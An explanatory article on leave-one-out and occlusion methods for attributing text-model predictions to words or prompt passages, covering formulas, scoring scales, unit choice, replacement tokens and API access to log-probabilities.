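# Leave-one-out and occlusion explanations for text models

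## What a leave-one-out explanation is and where the method came from

A leave-one-out explanation shows which words in a text a language model's prediction depended on. Researchers delete one word, run the model again and record how much the output changes, then put the word back and repeat with the next one. They also call the method occlusion, a term from work on images, where they cover a patch of the picture.

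In an invented example, a classifier (a model that sorts texts into fixed categories) labels the hotel review "The staff were friendly but the room was filthy" negative with a probability of 0.92. Deleting "filthy" lowers that probability to 0.31, so the word scores 0.61, the size of the drop. Deleting "but" lowers it only to 0.85, a score of 0.07. Deleting "friendly" raises it to 0.97, so "friendly" scores −0.05, which means it counted against the label. Deleting any of the other six words barely changes the probability. On screen, a user would see the review with "filthy" in a strong colour and "but" in a faint one.

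### What the method needs from a model

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word may be split into several. Explanations meant for people mostly score whole words, but the unit removed can be as small as a token or as large as a document. A classifier outputs class probabilities, one for each label, that add up to 1. A model call is one run of the model on one text, and each deletion requires one.

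Encoder and decoder models produce class probabilities differently. An encoder model such as BERT processes a text in both directions, and a small extra layer, trained for the task, converts the result into a probability for each label. A decoder model such as Llama processes text from left to right and predicts the next token, so the user has to phrase the classification task as a prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, used a fixed prompt and one label word or short phrase per class. They took the probabilities the model assigned to those labels as continuations of the prompt and rescaled them to add up to 1. The deletions then work the same way for both kinds of model.

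The procedure needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues at Workday, a business software company, assume a black-box setting, in which the user can send in text and get probabilities back but has no access to the model's parameters, internal activations or gradients. Many companies are in that position because they use models through an API, a programming interface to a system that someone else runs. The model does have to return probabilities, because if it returned only the winning label, most deletions would show no effect, and the few that changed the label would all look equally important.

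Leave-one-out is also a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains the predictions of an existing model. The alternative is to build a model designed to be interpretable, such as one that extracts a snippet of the text and predicts from that snippet alone. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" should also be checked. Their example is attention, the weights a model uses to mix information from different tokens. Researchers had treated these weights as explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

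### From data tables and photographs to text

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published an early general version of the idea in 2008, for models that predict from a list of features. They defined the contribution of a feature's value as the model's original prediction minus its average prediction when that feature takes other values. The average stands in for the feature's absence, which most models, including text models, have no way to represent.

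Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did the equivalent with photographs. To find out whether an image classifier was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings, they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Occlusion measures how much each part of a picture affects the output, which can differ from how strongly a feature inside the network responds to that part.

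Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky brought erasure to text models in 2016. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, units inside the network, and whole words, and drew heat maps of word importance for a sentiment classifier.

Their most ambitious experiment searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the label, rather than deleting one word at a time. They started with about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which averaged 120 words and rated separate aspects of the hotel from 1 to 5. For each of four aspects (service, location, rooms and value), they kept the 50,000 reviews in which that aspect's rating differed most from the others. Trying every combination of words is infeasible in reviews this long, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose which words to delete. The reward for changing the label shrank as the number of deleted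 words grew.

They ran this search on two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM (an older kind of network that processes a text word by word) and a memory network with attention. The deletions mostly fell on phrases about the aspect in question. The LSTM needed more deletions before its label changed, and sometimes the search removed passages about a different aspect. The LSTM was also less accurate, at 29.8% against 39.4% for the memory network on the five-way room ratings, and 30.5% against 38.0% on value. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky took the tidier explanations as a sign of the better model. That may be right, but the comparison of explanations rests on sample reviews, and an untidy explanation can accurately describe a classifier that relies on irrelevant text.

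### Other ways of scoring words

Leave-one-out explanations are usually compared with four other methods. The oldest of these for neural networks is the gradient score, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to the input. It measures how fast the class score would change if the input changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the month after Zeiler and Fergus's paper appeared. For text, researchers take the derivative with respect to the vector that represents each token, and a common variant multiplies the gradient by that vector.

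Gradients can miss an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, though setting x back to 0 would wipe out the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, the zero vector), follows the straight line from there to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

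$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output and i indexes the input dimensions. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the baseline x′ to the input x.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe LIME, a method that works without gradients, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME deletes random subsets of words, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Its coefficients are the word scores. They tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and the explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class, which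 means much of that accuracy would not have carried over to other texts.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. To score word i, take every subset S of the other words, measure how much the output changes when i joins S, and form a weighted average:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

A word's Shapley value is a weighted sum of the changes in the model's output when the word is added to each possible set S of the other words, with all remaining words absent. The leave-one-out score is the term in which S contains all the other words, and its weight is 1/n for a text of n words. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that no other way of dividing an output into a sum of per-feature scores meets three conditions they consider desirable. They called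 their version for machine learning models SHAP.

These methods can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each number. Leave-one-out gives each number a score of 1, because setting either to zero reduces the output to zero, so the scores add up to twice the output. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different quantities. The leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one input while keeping the others.

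### Faithfulness, and how to test for it

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg say it must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Most readers would pick out "filthy" in the hotel review, but that isn't evidence that the classifier relied on the word. People can't judge faithfulness by examining the explanation more carefully either, because anyone who understood what the model was doing wouldn't need the explanation.

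Users making better decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were meaningless. Mistaking an explanation for a faithful one is more serious when a judge consults a model that predicts reoffending and the explanation is persuasive but false. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness unattainable, because any explanation simplifies the model, and they argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness.

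DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, supplied two measures that have become standard. Write m(x) for the model's probability of its predicted class on the text x, and r for the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), the fall in confidence when those words are removed together;
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r), the fall in confidence when only those words remain.

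A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

ERASER also includes passages that human annotators marked as evidence, so it can test whether explanations that agree with people are also more faithful to the model. On movie reviews, attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME did, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet removing LIME's top words lowered the same model's confidence more, by 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores, averaged over cuts from 1% to 50% of the text. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored higher than attention on both measures. Neither agreement nor disagreement with people is therefore a reliable sign of how faithful an explanation is.

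If r is a single word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score, 0.61 for "filthy", so leave-one-out picks the best single word by construction. Comprehensiveness tests something the method has not already computed only when several words are removed together. Sundararajan and colleagues object to removal tests more broadly, on the grounds that a score may drop simply because inputs damaged in this way were absent from the network's training data.

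### Who uses it now

Zhang and colleagues apply leave-one-out explanations to the kind of text classifier that companies use in human resources and finance for risk screening, policy compliance and routing support tickets. They recommend the method for checks before deployment and for selective audits, because calling the model once per word takes a lot of computation if done for every decision. In their trial in staff-case triage and financial screening, auditors objected to some of the explanations from encoder models because correcting a typo changed the highlighted reason.

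A smaller and more exploratory use comes from civil engineering. In *AISA*, Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026) trained small classifiers on 102,922 US reports of severe workplace injuries to assign standard codes for the event and for the injury's source, nature and body part. They deleted each word of a report in turn and recomputed the probabilities to highlight the words that influenced each code. A safety officer can then see that one phrase drove the choice of body part and another the choice of event, or that the same word influenced both. The highlights explain a classifier's choice even when it is wrong, and on held-out reports the top code for the source of the injury was correct 69% of the time.

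The largest recent growth is in context attribution, which scores the parts of a prompt by their effect on a language model's response. A chatbot that answers from search results may have a dozen documents in its prompt, and the user wants to know which of them shaped the answer. Because there are no class labels, researchers usually measure the log-probability of the model's original response with and without each passage. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), from Google Research and Yale, write in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that such scores are useful for crediting sources, cutting passages that don't affect the response, and detecting some attacks that involve malicious text planted in the context.

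Several current tools are based directly on leave-one-out. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compare four current tools. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation, and TracLLM, from 2025, combines similar scores with a search through long prompts. The other two are closer to LIME and Shapley values. ContextCite fits a linear model to random deletions, and TokenShapley works at the level of single tokens.

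Trinh and colleagues also identify a problem that arises when the model already knows what a passage says. Suppose a passage of software documentation correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a library, and the model learned the same fact in training. Deleting the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage scores close to zero even though it fully supports the answer. To measure the effect, they compared each tool's ranking of passages before and after further training a model on some of the relevant material. With Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale that runs to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it said, and software that discards low-scoring passages may remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

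## How the importance scores are computed

Software computes leave-one-out scores for a text of n words in three steps:

1. Run the model on the full text and record which class gets the highest probability.
2. For each word in turn, run the model on the occluded text, which is the text without that word, and subtract the recorded class's probability there from its probability on the full text.
3. Rank the words from the highest score to the lowest.

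Write f(x) for the model's output for the recorded class on the text x, and x∖i for the same text without word i. Then

$$\text{Imp}(i) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

A word's importance score is the model's output on the full text minus its output with that word removed. Scoring all n words in a text takes n + 1 model calls, one for the full text and one for each removal. Some versions replace the word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, but the subtraction is the same.

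The score must compare probabilities for the same class before and after the deletion. In the hotel review, deleting "filthy" reduced the probability of "negative" from 0.92 to 0.31. If "positive" is the only other label, the model now predicts it with probability 0.69. Comparing the probabilities of the two predicted labels would give "filthy" a score of 0.23 instead of 0.61, and would give zero to a word whose deletion changed the prediction from 92% "negative" to 92% "positive".

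A positive score means the word supported the label, and a negative score, like that of "friendly" in the hotel review, means the word counted against it. A score of zero means only that removing the word made no difference, perhaps because the model didn't use it or because the rest of the text carried the same information.

Researchers who want to know why a model makes mistakes can compute the scores for the correct label instead of the predicted one. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did this for sentences from film reviews and looked for the most negative scores, which belong to the words that most misled the model. These included "revelatory" in the unfavourable sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and "bonehead" in a sentence praising a film as the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer.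 In most of their examples, the context cancelled or reversed a word's usual strong sentiment. If they had used the predicted label, these words would have tended to score positive wherever the model was wrong, because they helped to produce the wrong answer.

### Probability, log-probability, log-odds and margin

The output f can be the label's probability p, its logarithm log p, or its log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities are easy to read, but a probability near 0 or 1 can move only slightly in one direction. If the model gives its label 0.98, a word that supports the label can score as much as 0.98, while a word that counts against it cannot score below −0.02. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

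Here is an invented case with two words, A and B, using natural logarithms:

| Scale | Full text | Without A | Without B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.995 | 0.030 | −0.015 |
| Log-probability | −0.020 | −0.051 | −0.005 | 0.031 | −0.015 |
| Log-odds | 3.89 | 2.94 | 5.29 | 0.95 | −1.40 |

Removing A changes the probability twice as much as removing B does, but removing B changes the log-odds more. With the full text, the odds are 49 to 1 in favour of the label. Removing A lowers them to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.6, and removing B raises them to 199 to 1, a factor of about 4. Log-odds scores measure these factors, so a move from 98% to 99.5% counts as a large one.

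The signed ranking is still the same on all three scales. Every word's score starts from the same f(x), so the order depends only on the outputs for the occluded texts, with the word whose removal leaves the lowest output first. Log-probability and log-odds both rise with probability, so they put those outputs in the same order. Zhang and colleagues rank by signed score, so their top word would be the same on any of these scales. But software that ranks by absolute value, or colours words by strength regardless of direction, would show A as the most important word on the probability scale and B on the log-odds scale.

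The log-odds score has an older name, weight of evidence. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization*, compute it for single tokens with logarithms to base 2, so that a score of 1 means the token doubled the odds of the label. In statistics, the weight of evidence for a hypothesis h against an alternative h′ is the amount by which a piece of evidence e shifts the log-odds between them. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) gives the equivalent form

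$$\text{woe}(h : e) = \log \frac{p(e \mid h)}{p(e \mid h')}$$

which is positive when the evidence is more probable under h than under h′. The equivalence follows from Bayes' theorem. A leave-one-out score inherits this reading only if the model's output on the occluded text is what the model would believe without the word, and a classifier that has to process a sentence with a hole in it may produce something else.

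The alternative h′ can be "any other label" or one particular label. Choosing the runner-up gives a score based on the margin, the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival. With two classes the margin is 2p − 1, so the signed ranking stays the same, but with three or more it can change. Suppose a classifier of support tickets gives 0.70 to billing, 0.20 to refunds and 0.10 to technical faults. Removing word C changes these to 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, while removing word D changes them to 0.62, 0.36 and 0.02. The probability of billing falls by 0.10 without C and 0.08 without D, so C matters slightly more by that measure. The margin of billing over refunds falls from 0.50 to 0.38 without C and to 0.26 without D, so D matters twice as much by margin. D better explains why the ticket went to billing instead of refunds. HEDGE, a 2020 method that splits a text into smaller and smaller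 phrases, scores them by margin, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*.

The scale also matters when researchers compare or average scores across texts, because f(x) then differs from text to text. Li and colleagues measured the proportional increase in the negative log-probability of the correct label when they erased a word. The negative log-probability approaches zero as the model becomes certain, so a fall in the label's probability from 0.98 to 0.95 scores 1.54, more than a fall from 0.60 to 0.31, which scores 1.29. Averaged over the test sentences that contained it, "masterpiece" scored 104 for a bidirectional LSTM, 32 for a one-directional LSTM and 3.3 for a plain recurrent network. Li and colleagues concluded that the bidirectional model was the most sensitive to sentiment words. Some of the gap in scores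 may come from dividing by the original negative log-probability, which is smaller for a model that starts out more certain.

### What to remove at once

So far the unit has been a word. The formula works equally well for smaller and larger units, but the choice affects the scores.

Although models process text as tokens, scoring a word requires removing all of its tokens together, because their separate scores may not add up to the word's score. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and a classifier labels "The staff were unhelpful" negative with a probability of 0.95. Removing the whole word leaves "The staff were", which gets 0.55, so the word scores 0.40. Removing only "un" leaves "The staff were helpful", which gets 0.03, so "un" scores 0.92. Removing only "helpful" leaves "The staff were un", which gets 0.75, so "helpful" scores 0.20. The two token scores add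 up to 1.12, which is almost three times the word's score and more than the largest possible drop in probability, 1. Most of the excess comes from removing "un", which reverses the sentence's meaning instead of just removing information. The sum can also be too small. If a model can still recognise a rare name with any one of its four tokens missing, each token scores close to zero, however much the name matters.

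Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, lets users define such groups. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the place name "Palm Coast" is a single unit. Monteiro Paes and Wei's team, mostly at IBM Research, automate the grouping with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Their software cuts each sentence into phrases of at most ten words, keeps noun phrases together, and skips punctuation and fixed parts of the prompt such as the heading "Context:". It can also score whole sentences first and then break up only the highest-scoring ones. When the team asked machine learning practitioners to compare this mixture with sentence scores alone, 56% preferred the mixture, but a majority that small could be due to chance.

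For long prompts, the natural units are larger. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into the parts developers assemble it from: system instructions, worked examples, retrieved passages, conversation turns, tool outputs and saved memories. A developer can act on a score for one of these parts, for instance by dropping a passage or rewriting an instruction.

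Larger units tend to get larger scores because they contain more text. Before testing a ranking that mixes phrases with sentences, Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide each unit's score by its number of tokens. Scores at different levels can still agree well. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) scored the parts of documents that a language model used to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several articles. The score for removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the scores for removing its sentences one at a time. This agreement is much closer than in the "unhelpful" example, probably in part because most sentences in such a collection are irrelevant to the answer, so most of the sums consist of numbers near zero.

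### Reading a label's probability from a decoder model

To get class probabilities from a decoder model, Zhang and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the label words. Write prompt(x) for the fixed prompt with the text x inside it, and v_k for the label token of class k. Then

$$P(y_k \mid x) = \frac{p(v_k \mid \text{prompt}(x))}{\sum_j p(v_j \mid \text{prompt}(x))}$$

The software then occludes only words in x and leaves the surrounding instructions intact. Otherwise, the scores would also reflect the effect of garbled instructions.

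Rescaling can hide the effect of removing a word. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.60, "positive" 0.20, and other tokens the remaining 0.20. The rescaled probability of "negative" is 0.75. Removing a word then halves both label probabilities, to 0.30 and 0.10, because the model has become more likely to begin with a remark that the review is unclear. The rescaled probability is still 0.75, so the word scores zero, even though removing it made both labels much less likely. Recording the total probability of all the labels alongside the scores would reveal the drop.

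Labels of more than one token need a further rule, because the first token may be the same for different labels, such as "very positive" and "very negative". Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding up the log-probabilities of the label's tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. Every extra token can only lower the total, which puts long labels at a disadvantage and can change the predicted class. Using short labels of equal length avoids this problem.

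### Scoring a whole response

In context attribution, the model's response takes the place of the label. Let Q be the question, C the set of passages in the prompt and R the response the model gave. The leave-one-out score that Liu and colleagues use for a passage s is

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s\})$$

For each removal, the software appends the original response to the shortened prompt instead of having the model write a new one. In one forward pass, the model computes the probability of each response token given everything before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to log p(R). The score is the drop in log p(R) when the passage is removed, so a score of 2.3 means the response was about ten times as likely with the passage as without it. The score uses logarithms because even a fluent response of a hundred tokens has a tiny probability of appearing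 word for word.

In practice, one or two tokens may account for most of a score. Suppose the response is "It closed in 2019", and its four tokens have log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 with the passage in place, and −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and −3.0 without it. The score is 3.0, and 2.8 of that comes from "2019". Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide the total by the number of tokens so that long and short responses are comparable, which makes the score 0.75. This division cannot change the order of passages for one response, but it makes a single decisive fact look minor in a long answer. If the same sentence were part of a 200-token response and the other tokens' log-probabilities did not change when the passage was removed, the average would be 0.015.

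A more direct remedy is to score only the part of the response the user is asking about. Miglani and colleagues let the user supply the target text, such as a list of hobbies the model attributed to a person, and measure how each part of the prompt affects the probability of that text. The target can be as small as one token. Because log-probabilities add up, the score for a whole response is exactly the sum of its token scores, so software can compute the token scores once and add them up for any stretch the user selects. Sengupta and colleagues also consider explaining the entire distribution over the next token, including tokens the model did not choose. Subtraction no longer works in that case, so they use a measure of shared information.

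### Which models give enough access

Scoring one-token labels requires the probabilities of a few possible next tokens. Many APIs that return probabilities give them only for the k most likely tokens, which may not include the ones needed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that removing an important unit can make the original output so improbable that its tokens drop off this list, which leaves the score missing where it would have been largest.

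Scoring a fixed response requires log-probabilities for the text sent to the model as well as the text it generates. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get these. With Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's software for serving models, the operator has to turn on an option when launching the server and then ask for the prompt's log-probabilities in each request, according to an answer on the company's forum under *Add scores output from TGI*.

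Commercial APIs offer less, and several have recently become more restrictive. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of late November 2026, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they provide no log-probabilities.

Even a permitted request for log-probabilities may fail. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested earlier models with reasoning switched off and got the log-probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. When they asked GPT-5.2 or 5.4 for two or more alternatives, the server returned an error, though one developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer found that the log-probabilities came back empty whenever a required output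 format limited the model's answer to a set of labels, which is a common way to get clean labels.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Dong (2025) announced them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. A developer, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), a paper on tracing a text to the model that wrote it, listed Anthropic's Claude in January 2025 among the models that do not provide log-probabilities.

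Reasoning models cause difficulties even when a company supplies the probabilities. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Once it has concluded in those steps that a review is negative, it gives the label "negative" a probability close to 1, which doesn't reflect how likely it was to reach a different conclusion. A faithful probability would have to average over many different chains of reasoning.

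### When only text comes back

If a classifier returns only a label, the user can run each text many times with random sampling and count how often each label appears. The share of runs that give a label is an estimate of its probability, which can be used in the same leave-one-out formula. With 100 runs per text, the estimate moves in steps of 0.01, so small scores can't be distinguished from noise, and the method needs 100 times as many model calls.

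For free text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the model write a new response to each occluded prompt and measure how similar it is to the original one. The unit whose removal changes the response most gets the highest score. They tried several measures of similarity:

- the similarity of two embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a separate model represents the meaning of each response;
- BERTScore, which matches the two responses token by token using such representations;
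- BARTScore, the probability that a separate model would produce the original response when given the new one;
- the odds, according to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, that the original response implies the new one.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then checked these substitutes on a news summariser and a model that answers questions about a paragraph, where they could also see the log-probabilities. Ranking the units by log-probability gave noticeably different results from ranking them by any of the text-only scores. BERTScore came closest on the news summaries. When only text is available, the SHAP software library uses a close relative of BARTScore. Scores from this relative had a similarity to the log-probability scores of 0.61 on the summaries and 0.78 on the questions, where 1 would mean the same pattern of scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend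 log-probabilities wherever they are available.

In their user study of 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, between 55% and 60% thought the explanations from the substitute, BERTScore, better reflected how the model had produced its summary, and about 35% chose the log-probability ones. The study's conclusion that having only text may sometimes be no disadvantage relies heavily on this result. But the participants could not see what the model depended on, so they were judging plausibility, not faithfulness.

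Leave-one-out did somewhat worse with text alone when compared with a variant of LIME that removes up to three units at a time and makes about ten times as many model calls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. With log-probabilities, leave-one-out's results were 2% to 4% below the LIME variant's. With Flan-UL2, a larger model that they could reach only as text through an API, the shortfall was 11% on one set of news articles and 14% on the other. The model and the output measure both changed between these tests, so either could explain the larger shortfall. Similarity is also a crude measure for single words. Removing one word often leaves the response identical, which gives a score of exactly zero. At other times the model rephrases the same answer, and the word's score reflects a change of style.

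Users can also ask the model which parts of the prompt it relied on. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) distinguishes such answers from attribution, because they justify the output without isolating the inputs that influenced it. One way to test the model's answer is to remove a passage it named and run the model again.

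## What is put in place of the removed word

A text model cannot represent a missing word, so software that removes a word must either close the gap or put something in it. This choice affects the word's score, and can account for most of the score if the word is unimportant.

### Seven options for one word

Take the hotel review again, "The staff were friendly but the room was filthy", and remove "friendly". If each word is one token, the common options are:

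| Replacement | What the model processes | Tokens | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain deletion) | The staff were but the room was filthy | 8 | Five words move up one position, and the grammar breaks |
| Zero vector | The staff were but the room was filthy | 9 | The vector in the gap belongs to no word |
| Padding token | The staff were PAD but the room was filthy | 9 | Models normally ignore this token |
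| Unknown-word token | The staff were UNK but the room was filthy | 9 | This token is rare in training texts |
| Mask token | The staff were MASK but the room was filthy | 9 | A classifier's own training texts do not contain it |
| Position hidden from attention | The staff were but the room was filthy | 9 | The position numbers skip from 3 to 5 |
| Words from a language model | The staff were rude but the room was filthy, and other versions | 9 | The grammar mostly survives, but the new word has its own meaning |

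Plain deletion works with any model, including one behind an API. Whether it damages the grammar depends on the word. Deleting "filthy" from "the filthy room" leaves good English, while deleting "room" does not.

A zero vector is a list of zeros that replaces the list of numbers representing the word. Some papers also call the padding token "zero" because it is number 0 in BERT's vocabulary. Padding tokens fill up short texts so that software can process texts of different lengths together. The software normally makes the model skip these tokens, but when one replaces a word, the model has to process it like any other token. The unknown-word token stands for text the tokenizer cannot represent, which is rare now that tokenizers split uncommon words into pieces.

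The mask token comes from BERT's original training, in which the model learned to predict the words it replaced. Developers then fine-tune BERT into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples, which contain no mask tokens.

Attention masking hides a position by setting the attention weights on it to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this differs from deletion because the remaining words keep their original positions. Masking also requires access to the model's internals.

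### Why unfamiliar inputs distort the scores

Most of these replacements produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data. Kim and colleagues give an example in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization*. Their classifier labelled the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, cutting the odds by a factor of almost six, but replacing it with the word "a" lowered it only to 0.977. The comma's high score therefore came from the padding token rather than the comma itself.

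Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that labels any ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and changes the label, so almost every word looks important. In a negative review, deleting words leaves the label negative, so every word looks irrelevant. The scores would then measure the classifier's sensitivity to grammar, regardless of the sentiment of the words.

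In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues raised an older form of the worry, that the output may have fallen only because the input was strange. Sundararajan and colleagues object to removal tests on similar grounds. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing. They say that for one trained model the cause is clear, because the software replaced the word and the output changed. A model trained on such inputs might have behaved differently, but it would be a different model.

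Hase and colleagues argue that people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned about a word from its training data. The data largely determine the model's output on ordinary texts. On a kind of input that never occurred in training, the output depends on other factors, including the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and what they call the model prior, the tendencies a model has before it learns from the data. The leave-one-out score subtracts the output on the occluded text, so these factors affect the score.

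The effect of the replacement is clearest in a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token turns every text into the same lone mask, which was not in the training data, so the classifier's output for it can depend on the random seed. Suppose two classifiers trained with different seeds both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the lone mask 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The score for "good", which is the drop in probability when the word is masked, is then 0.45 for the first classifier and 0.05 for the second.

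Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. The argument shows that seed and prior can affect the scores, but not by how much. In the dictionary example the mask replaces the whole input, whereas masking one word of a hundred-word review leaves 99 words that still resemble the training data.

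### Which replacement disturbs a model least

Hase and colleagues compared five of the options by measuring how accurate classifiers were with each one. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, using different random seeds. One dataset was SST-2, which contains sentences and phrases from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The other was SNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. They removed the same tokens for every option, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement.

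Using mask tokens or hiding the positions of removed words reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. With RoBERTa on the same task, it was up to 4.7 points lower when words were deleted than when their positions were hidden. Replacing words with ones from a language model reduced accuracy the most, often to more than 10 points below the best option.

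The good result for mask tokens is surprising because Kim and colleagues had excluded them from their own comparison as obviously out-of-distribution for a classifier. The result is probably due to BERT's pretraining, in which the model learned to treat a mask as an unknown word.

The poor result for language-model words is harder to interpret. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the input is. But a language model that fills in half a film review may well write a fluent review with the opposite verdict, and a classifier that follows the new words will then fail to predict the original label. Low accuracy could therefore mean that the replacements added misleading evidence, rather than that they looked strange. The experiment also removed at least a fifth of each text, far more than leave-one-out removes from all but very short texts.

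### Training the model on occluded texts

If the problem is that models were not trained on occluded texts, developers can add some to the training data. In Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training text that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. The resulting models were 0.7 points less accurate on intact texts, on average across six datasets, but up to 22.9 points more accurate on occluded texts. The differences between replacements also almost disappeared. With this training, Hase and colleagues consider plain deletion, mask tokens or hidden positions acceptable.

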